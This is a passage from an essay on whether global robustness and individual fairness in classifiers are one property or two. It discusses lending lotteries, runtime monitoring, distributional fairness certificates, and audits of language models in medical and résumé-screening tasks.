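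The lender can run the lottery better by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 each day and approving every applicant who scores above it. Everyone has the same chance of approval as before, but the applicants with scores of 0.48 and 0.52 now get different decisions on only 4% of days, and people with identical files who apply on the same day always get the same decision. Dwork and colleagues' formula gives the same result for both lotteries, because it compares each person's chance of approval and not how often two people get different decisions.

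A gradual lottery also has to cover a wide range of applicants. If a regulator allows the chance of approval to rise by at most five percentage points for every $1,000 of income, going from no chance to certainty takes at least $20,000. Within that range, the lender will sometimes refuse a stronger applicant and approve a weaker one, at least if it draws separately for each.

An engineer would have little use for a lottery. A car that reads a photograph as a stop sign with 60% probability will miss four such signs in ten, however smoothly the probability varies from one photograph to the next. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to photographs, but a classifier that then reports the most common answer has a cutoff again. The case for a lottery is specific to people. It gives an applicant just below a cutoff, who would otherwise have no chance, nearly the same chance as somebody just above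 it.

### Whether to cover every possible input

Covering fewer inputs can also avoid the collapse. The collapse requires a chain of covered inputs from refusal to approval, each within δ of the next. If the rule covers only inputs that actually occur, and these leave a gap wider than δ, a classifier can put its boundary in the gap without breaking the rule.

This helps with road signs more than with loans, although the formula is the same in both cases. The images between a stop sign and a speed limit sign are mostly blends that no camera will ever photograph, so the boundary can run through images that don't matter. But the incomes between those of a refused applicant and an approved one belong to real people. If the incomes of 10,000 applicants were spread evenly between nothing and $100,000, there would be one every $10. Applicants are farther apart when the lender also compares debts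 and other features, but a large lender will still have many near its cutoff.

There are good reasons to cover every possible input anyway. Future applicants are unknown, and an attacker can target any exception. Boetius and Leue add that a network is highly likely to receive inputs unlike any it has processed before.

The argument against applying the rule to every input is that many inputs describe nobody. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. They regard certificates for every input as the gold standard, but think that covering such cases makes the certificates needlessly hard to obtain. They report that Benussi and colleagues' method could take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors to train a network with only 32 hidden neurons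 to be fair on every input. Requiring fairness for imaginary applicants may also reduce accuracy for real ones.

A fairness rule needs at least one real person in each pair it compares, but the other can be imaginary. If a model treats two imaginary three-year-old billionaires differently, nobody is wronged. But suppose a lender's model rejects A, and the lender has never had a male applicant with her finances. An auditor changes the sex on her file, and the model approves the imaginary man. A is real, and she has learned that the model rejected her because of her sex.

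The invented person should at least be possible, though. If a census record describes someone as a husband, changing only the entry for sex produces a female husband, a combination that may be very rare in the training data. If the prediction changes, the cause may be this unusual combination and not the person's sex. Engineers have a similar problem with images of noise, where a change of label may reveal nothing about how the classifier handles photographs.

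### Checking the decisions a model has made

The narrowest rule covers only decisions that a model has actually made. Gupta and colleagues call it runtime robustness. A record of inputs x₁ to xₙ and the model's decisions on them satisfies the rule if

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ δ implies D(h(xᵢ), h(xⱼ)) ≤ ε, for all i and j from 1 to n.

This is a property of the record, and a model can produce a good record one year and a bad one the next. For an infinite input space, Gupta and colleagues prove two things about its relation to global robustness:

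1. Every record of a globally robust model satisfies the runtime rule.
2. A model whose record satisfies the runtime rule may still not be globally robust.

If a model is globally robust, its record contains no violations, because the global rule covers every pair of inputs in the space, including those in the record. A record without violations doesn't prove that the model is globally robust, because a finite record always leaves out some inputs from an infinite space, and a violation may be among them. For example, a lender that has had only female applicants can have a perfect record and still be ready to discriminate against the first man who applies. A single pair in the record that violates the rule proves that the model is not globally robust, and later decisions cannot remove that violation from the record.

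When Clemont, Gupta and colleagues' monitoring program, finds a conflict in the record, it lists every past input that was similar to the new one but got a different decision, so that a person can investigate. The program needs access only to the model's inputs and decisions, not its internals. The hard part is searching the record quickly enough as it grows, and in one test it reached 10.5 million decisions.

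They ran it on three datasets about people and recorded how often a decision conflicted with an earlier one. For networks trained without a fairness requirement, taken from two earlier studies, the results were:

| Dataset | Networks from Khedr and Shoukry | Networks from Ruoss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| German (credit risk) | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult (income) | 23.2% | 0.1% |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 55.4% | 1.8% |

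Robust or fair training generally lowered the rate of violations, but rarely to zero. Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst image classifiers from a public benchmark and compared them on photographs, some deliberately altered. The best model's violation rate was about 79% lower than the worst model's on CIFAR-10 and 76% lower on ImageNet, but only 8% lower on CIFAR-100.

A lower rate of semantic violations doesn't always mean a better model. The rate usually fell when Gupta and colleagues corrupted images more severely. They suspect that the program stopped comparing the corrupted images with the originals because it no longer counted them as similar. Likewise, if nobody similar to an applicant has ever applied, the program cannot flag a violation, however badly the model treats that applicant.

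A high alarm rate doesn't always mean a worse model either. If a tenth of applicants to the lender with a $40,000 cutoff and a $2,000 tolerance earn between $38,000 and $42,000, there will be few alarms at first. As the record fills up, nearly every new applicant in that band will have an earlier neighbour on the other side of the cutoff, and the rate will approach 10% although the model hasn't changed. Gupta and colleagues note that decision boundaries cause no trouble if inputs near them never appear, but a lender with many applicants will see some near the cutoff.

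Monitoring is probably more useful for loans than for driving. If the lender refused A in January and approved C in June, the alarm in June comes late, but the lender can reopen A's file. Driving through a stop sign cannot be undone, though the engineer can still use the monitor to find faults to fix before the next journey.

### Certificates for a plausible population

Wicker and colleagues look for a guarantee that a lender can have in advance without covering three-year-old billionaires. For each person x, they define

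g(x) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

Doherty and colleagues measure unfairness by the largest value of g over all possible people. Wicker and colleagues instead use its average over a population, and require that

the average of g(x) is at most ε for every population within γ of the observed one.

The distance between populations is the Wasserstein distance, so γ limits how far, on average, people's files would have to move to turn one population into the other. When γ is zero, the rule covers only the people in the data, and raising γ extends it to populations less like them. The people compared with x don't have to come from the population, so the rule can pair a plausible person with an invented one.

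The certificate takes three steps to compute.

1. For each observed person, draw a box around everybody within δ by the fairness distance. Interval bound propagation, which Ma and colleagues also use, then gives a range for the score. The width of that range is an upper bound on g(x). This takes about as much work as running the network twice.
2. Allow for a different population by enlarging the boxes. Each person's box can grow by a different amount, as long as the total growth stays within a budget set by γ.
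3. Find the way of spending this budget that makes the average bound as large as possible. Wicker and colleagues prove that no population within γ can have a larger average than this.

They tested the method on US census data, with gender as the protected attribute and two-layer networks of 256 neurons per layer. These are the results for predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000. The last column is the certified average gap with γ = 0.1.

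| Training | Accuracy | Bound for the observed people | Bound for any population within γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute left out | 82.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| Penalty on the bound for observed people | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Penalty on the bound for any nearby population | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The bounds near 1 in the first two rows don't show that those networks are unfair. Interval bounds are often loose for networks that were not trained with them, so the method may be unable to prove anything. The average bound of 0.002 in the last row means that the score barely changes around the people tested, but a network could achieve this by giving nearly everybody a similar score. Accuracy also fell by almost ten percentage points.

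To see whether γ corresponds to anything real, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on people from California and applied them to other states. They estimated how far apart the states' populations were and used values of γ from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on the prediction task. Their lower bound on the worst average gap closely matched the worst gap they observed, and the certified upper bound was reasonably tight, especially for networks trained with their method. The method could train a network with 4,096 neurons in less than an hour on a laptop.

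The certificate is for a population that resembles the people in the sample, but a sample's average can differ from the population's by chance. By Wicker and colleagues' formula, the average from a sample of 1,000 people could be off by about 0.043, at 95% confidence. That is about as large as the certified value of 0.042 in the last row of the table, so the true figure could be about twice as high. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require about 18,000 people.

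The other weakness is that the guarantee concerns an average, and a larger sample doesn't change that. An average gap of 0.042 could mean that everybody has a gap of 0.042, or that 42 people in every 1,000 have a gap of 1 and the other 958 have none. A gap of 1 means that somebody similar gets a completely different score. An engineer can use an average like this to estimate how often ordinary camera faults will mislead a car, but it gives little protection against an attacker, who would look for the inputs with large gaps. For fairness, the 42 people are in much the same position as the strong candidates in Dwork and colleagues' examples, whom a decision-maker could reject while keeping the group's overall figures acceptable.

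## Whether models that pass one test pass the other

By definition, fairness with tolerances implies robustness, while dependency fairness and robustness do not imply each other. Real models might still tend to pass both tests or fail both, but only a few researchers have tested the same models for both properties.

### Four small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained a network with at most 50 neurons on each of four datasets and checked the networks against their single definition of robustness and fairness. For robustness, they tried many combinations of tolerance and confidence threshold. On the German credit data, they varied the tolerance from 0.001 to 1 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. They reported fairness results for two of the networks. The last two columns show confidence thresholds.

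| Network | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 71% | Violated below 0.7, proved above 0.75 | Proved above 0.5 for sex and for age |
| COMPAS | 74% | Proved above 0.5 | Violated at 0.5 for sex; violated at 0.5 and 0.99 for ethnicity, proved above 0.999 |
| Adult | 77% | Proved above 0.5 | Not reported |
| Law School | 94% | Proved above 0.5 | Not reported |

The COMPAS network passed the robustness test and failed the fairness test, but the confidence thresholds need correcting. The checking program approximates the network's probabilities, and because this network has three possible outputs, the approximation can be off by about 0.171. When Athavale and colleagues ran the pair that violated the ethnicity rule through the real network, the network's confidence was 0.969. So the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the result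 is undecided in between. Because of the same error, their own theorem implies that the robustness proof should cover only confidence above about 0.67, not 0.5. The network is therefore still both robust and unfair at thresholds from about 0.67 to 0.969.

This network is a real counterpart to the hypothetical lender that approves every man and refuses every woman. Changing a defendant's ethnicity can alter the network's answer, but small changes to other features don't. Athavale and colleagues don't report the tolerance they used for fairness, so the two defendants in the violating pair may also have differed slightly in other ways. But if those differences were within the tolerance of the robustness proof, they can't have changed the answer, so the difference in ethnicity must have changed it.

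### What a threshold of 0.5 leaves out

Athavale and colleagues proved the Adult and Law School networks robust at the lowest threshold they tried, 0.5. This is less of a success than it seems, because it means each network must give the same answer to everybody who matches on all the categories, whatever their age, working hours or test scores. The networks have only two possible answers, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the larger probability is never below 0.5 and equals 0.5 only in an exact tie. A threshold of 0.5 therefore exempts almost nobody, which makes the rule nearly as strict as one that forces a classifier to give a single answer to everyone in a connected space.

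When a network has two outputs, the program's approximation of confidence can be off by about 0.01, so the network could still change its answer if its confidence stayed below about 0.51 for the whole width of the tolerance on each side of the boundary. A useful classifier is unlikely to have such low confidence over a wide range.

The accuracies fit this explanation. In the German credit data, 70% of applicants are good risks. About 76% of people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and about 95% of students in the study behind the Law School data eventually passed the bar exam. These shares may have changed slightly when Athavale and colleagues removed incomplete records.

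| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 71% | about 70% |
| Adult | 77% | about 76% |
| Law School | 94% | about 95% |

None of the three networks does much better than a program that ignores its input. Athavale and colleagues also found that adding layers or neurons didn't improve accuracy. The comparison suggests that the Adult and Law School networks may have passed the robustness test by learning very little. It doesn't prove that they give everyone the same answer, because they could still use categories such as occupation. If either network does give everyone the same answer, it would also pass any fairness test.

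### A fair network that is not robust

The German credit network showed the opposite pattern to the COMPAS network. It passed the fairness test for sex and age at a threshold of 0.5 but was robust only above about 0.75. This looks like a counterexample to the derivation of robustness from fairness with tolerances, because with two answers and a threshold of 0.5, almost no inputs are exempt and so able to break the derivation's chain.

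The results are consistent only if the fairness check used a smaller tolerance than the robustness check, and even that is not enough. If the fairness check allowed any positive tolerance on every numerical feature, however small, a chain of small steps would link any two people with the same categories, and the network would have to give them the same answer. The robustness violations show that it doesn't, at least if the people in those pairs matched on their categories, as any tolerance below 1 would require. Apart from the loophole near 0.5, the fairness check must therefore have used a tolerance of zero on at least one numerical feature. The simplest explanation is that it used zero on all of them, which would match Athavale and colleagues' description of fairness as comparing people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. They would then have proved dependency fairness, which doesn't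 imply robustness. The network would ignore sex and age but could still change its answer after a small change in another feature, like a lender with a sharp income cutoff.

The robustness result for confidence above 0.75 is also weaker than it looks. Athavale and colleagues say it holds for all input distances. If the features run from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 1 covers everybody with the same categories, so anyone the network classifies with more than 75% confidence must get the same answer as everyone else who shares their categories. If the network gives both answers within one combination of categories, its confidence can't exceed 75% for anybody there, and the rule applies to none of them. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass because the rule applies to nobody.

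Their experiments therefore include a robust network that is unfair and a fair network that is not robust, as expected from the definitions when the two checks compare different pairs of people. Four networks would be too few to show whether the two properties usually occur together, even if all the certificates were more informative.

### Seven models ranked on both tests

In *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (2024, revised January 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues ranked seven models on robustness failures and fairness failures, with 1 as the best rank. The data concerned income, bank marketing, criminal defendants and employment. For each person, they searched for a small change to the record that would make the model's answer wrong, which they counted as a robustness failure. They also searched for a change after which the answer would depend on a sensitive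 attribute, which they counted as a fairness failure.

| Model | Robustness failures | Rank | Fairness failures | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 26.6% | 1 | 8.6% | 1 |
| AutoInt | 50.2% | 2 | 17.1% | 2 |
| DeepFM | 66.4% | 3 | 21.1% | 4 |
| TabTransformer | 74.2% | 4 | 17.2% | 3 |
| Transformer | 92.0% | 5 | 52.3% | 7 |
| Wide&Deep | 97.1% | 6 | 32.8% | 6 |
| MLP | 98.6% | 7 | 25.4% | 5 |

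The two rankings of the seven models are quite similar. Three models have the same rank on both tests, and no model moves by more than two places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.82. Fewer than 2% of random orderings would agree this well. Li and colleagues nevertheless say the rankings differ substantially, and they use the mismatch to argue for testing both properties together.

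The table above comes from two search methods, one designed for each kind of failure. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a single method of their own for both, and the agreement was weaker, with a rank correlation of about 0.32. BERT was still best on both tests, but Wide&Deep was second best on robustness and worst on fairness. The robustness failure rates of the six models other than BERT were all between 31% and 44%, so small differences could have changed their order. Together, the two experiments are modest evidence that stable models tend to be fairer, but the size of the effect depends a lot on the search method.

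A more basic problem with using these figures to compare the two properties is that Li and colleagues' robustness measure depends on the correct answers, unlike global robustness. If a lender refuses both A and B, and both would have repaid, the pair satisfies global robustness, but Li and colleagues' measure can count a failure for each woman. If a small change to a file turns a wrong decision into a right one, the change violates global robustness, but their measure doesn't count the corrected answer as a failure. A model can therefore do badly on their test because it was inaccurate to begin with. On the one unaltered test set for which they report accuracy, about 16% of answers were wrong.

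Their fairness measure does not use the correct answers, so the correlation is between accuracy under attack and consistency between people. This is not quite the comparison needed to settle whether global robustness and individual fairness are one property or two.

### Correct and consistent decisions

Li and colleagues also sort outcomes into four types that separate accuracy from fairness. An outcome is "true" if the decision about a person is correct and "false" otherwise. It is "fair" if people who differ only in sensitive attributes get the same decision and "biased" otherwise. Suppose applicants with the finances of A and C repay their loans, so approval is correct.

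| Decision on A | Decision on C | Type of outcome for A |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | true fair |
| refuse | refuse | false fair |
| approve | refuse | true biased |
| refuse | approve | false biased |

The lender's actual decisions are false biased for A. For C, they are true biased, because he got the correct decision and she didn't. Robustness and individual fairness share a formula that gives the same result for the top two rows, which is why critics call it a consistency condition and not fairness.

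Li and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, robust individual fairness, under which everybody similar to a person must get the correct decision even after small changes to the file. They prove that it implies both accuracy under small changes and individual fairness. That doesn't make the two one property, because the new requirement is stricter in that it demands correct decisions, and correctness isn't part of the shared formula.

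Their single search method could produce a true biased outcome for 72% of people on average, a false biased one for 19% and a false fair one for 16%. Some people were vulnerable to more than one type. Only 27% kept a correct and fair outcome throughout.

An example from Li and colleagues suggests why instability and unfairness might go together. A model predicted a 16-year-old girl's employment status from a written description. It gave the correct answer a probability of 0.878 when the description listed her race as Black and 0.895 when it listed more than one race. Li and colleagues then made the same edits to both descriptions, replacing the number of her school grade with the word "degree" and making one mention of her age unreadable. The probability fell to 0.581 for the first description and 0.476 for the second, which put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

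Before the edits, race made a difference of less than two percentage points, too little to change the answer so far from the threshold. After the edits, the difference was more than ten points, enough to change the answer. If a model is easy to push towards its decision boundary, even a slight dependence on race can change its answer there. But real applicants would not write "Grade degree" on a form, so the example shows how the two failures can interact, not how often the interaction harms real applicants.

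### Changing a patient's sex or rewording a sentence

Large language models allow a more direct comparison. A researcher can reword a prompt without changing its meaning, then change only a person's name or sex, and count how often each edit changes the same model's answer. Rewording tests robustness, and changing the sex tests dependency fairness. Both tests cover only a sample of prompts, so a good result on a few hundred doesn't establish a global property.

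Yang, Levy and colleagues ran both tests on 919 medical questions in *Compared to What?* (2026). They had removed questions where the patient's sex was relevant to the diagnosis. For each question, they swapped every word that indicated the patient's sex, and separately reworded one sentence so that about the same share of the text changed. In one later test, for example, the rewording only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Matching the amount changed matters because larger edits change more answers. For one yes-or-no question about patients, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of a model's answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%.

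| Model | Answers changed by swapping the sex | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

For the smaller model, the difference between the effects of the two edits could easily be due to chance. For the larger model, swapping the sex had a slightly greater effect than rewording, and the difference was statistically detectable.

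The second test suggests that the smaller model is sensitive to edits in general, whereas the first test alone would have led to the conclusion that it is biased about sex in roughly one question in seven. This supports the unifiers, since one weakness seems to explain both kinds of failure. The larger model was also about half as sensitive to each edit. But this compares only two models, built on different base models, so size may not be the reason.

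The rewording test helps explain a violation but does not justify it. If a woman would have received a different diagnosis as a man, the model violates dependency fairness, even if replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" would also have changed her diagnosis. Yang and colleagues ask whether a model is especially sensitive to sex, and leave open whether it should be sensitive to sex at all.

### Errors that all point the same way

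Two edits can also change decisions at the same rate but in different directions. Suppose rewording 100 women's loan applications changes 14 decisions, seven from approval to refusal and seven from refusal to approval. Changing the gender on the same applications to male also changes 14 decisions, but all from refusal to approval. Counting changes gives the same figure for both edits, although only the second shows that the lender disadvantages women.

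Yang and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. They gave models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Describing the person as female rather than male lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. For the larger of the two models, swapping the sex changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, because the model was usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 did not change its answer. Counting only changed answers would have made the model look almost unbiased, even though the shift was too consistent to be explained by chance.

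Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios, is harder to interpret. The reference person in each scenario is a white man aged 60. Changing his race to Black raised the larger model's log-odds of answering yes by an average of 1.00, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet they could not distinguish the effect of any of the 14 changes to sex, race or age from the effect of rewording.

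Their tests on these scenarios compared the size of the changes in the answers, not their direction. If rewording moved some answers up and others down by similar amounts, its average effect could be close to zero, while changing the race consistently moved answers towards yes. The result therefore shows that the model is unstable but doesn't rule out a consistent preference. Yang and colleagues also warn that some rewordings may change a prompt's meaning, which would make the baseline too high, and that failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none.

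### Names, spacing and typing errors on résumés

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, made a similar comparison with four models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job posting. They changed the first names on the résumés that each model ranked highest and counted how many dropped out of the top group. Changing the name to one typical of the other sex removed 31.8% of the résumés on average, and changing it to one typical of another race removed 31.7%.

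Then they replaced names with others typical of the same sex and race. The models were about as sensitive to these changes as to the earlier ones, so much of the effect comes from changing the name at all. Even replacing line breaks with spaces removed 28.0% of résumés on average, and 72.8% of the top five with one model.

The direction of the change also made a marked difference for the same model. Changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63.3% of its top five résumés, but the reverse change removed only 27.9%. General instability would not obviously favour one direction so strongly. Direction also mattered for race when the researchers changed clubs, awards and volunteering as well as names. Compared with changing the name alone, this removed an additional 16.4% of résumés on average for changes from white to Black, but only an additional 2.9% for changes from Black to white. So the models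 are generally unstable and also treat groups differently, and the total number of removed résumés doesn't separate the two effects.

A test can measure fairness without changing anyone's identity. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates, then varied the wording and layout while keeping the qualifications fixed. Across six open models, these edits changed the results of between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates, including some where a tie became a preference. Even for the model that recognised the stronger candidate most often, 78.1% of the time, the edits changed 29.6% of results.

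An engineer would call this a lack of robustness. But if two candidates are equally qualified and one had help with her writing, the distance between them is 0 when it is based on qualifications, and the fairness rule requires the same score for both. With that distance, the rewording test is also a test of individual fairness, although no sensitive attribute is involved, so the unifiers are right that the same experiment measures both properties in this case. Testing whether a model treats men and women alike requires a different edit.

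Audits that change only names have the opposite limitation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of racial bias, describes an audit that used real job postings and 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates. In each pair, one candidate had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. An audit of that size can detect even a slight preference for one group, because the effects of particular names tend to cancel out. But without a second edit that leaves race unchanged, it can't show how much of the change in an individual candidate's score comes from race and how much from general instability.

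Most of the models in these comparisons are small or several generations old, but the unfairness may not disappear as models improve. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard training methods for making models more helpful improved the quality of answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Those differences shrank under a training method that rewards a model for its answers to matched pairs of prompts, which differ only in who is asking or being described.

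They also had to make sure the trained models still adapted their answers when demographic information was relevant. Rewording that preserves meaning should never change an answer, but a patient's sex sometimes should, such as when a doctor is considering ovarian cancer. Yang and colleagues could treat every change caused by swapping the patient's sex as inappropriate only because they had first removed the questions where sex mattered.
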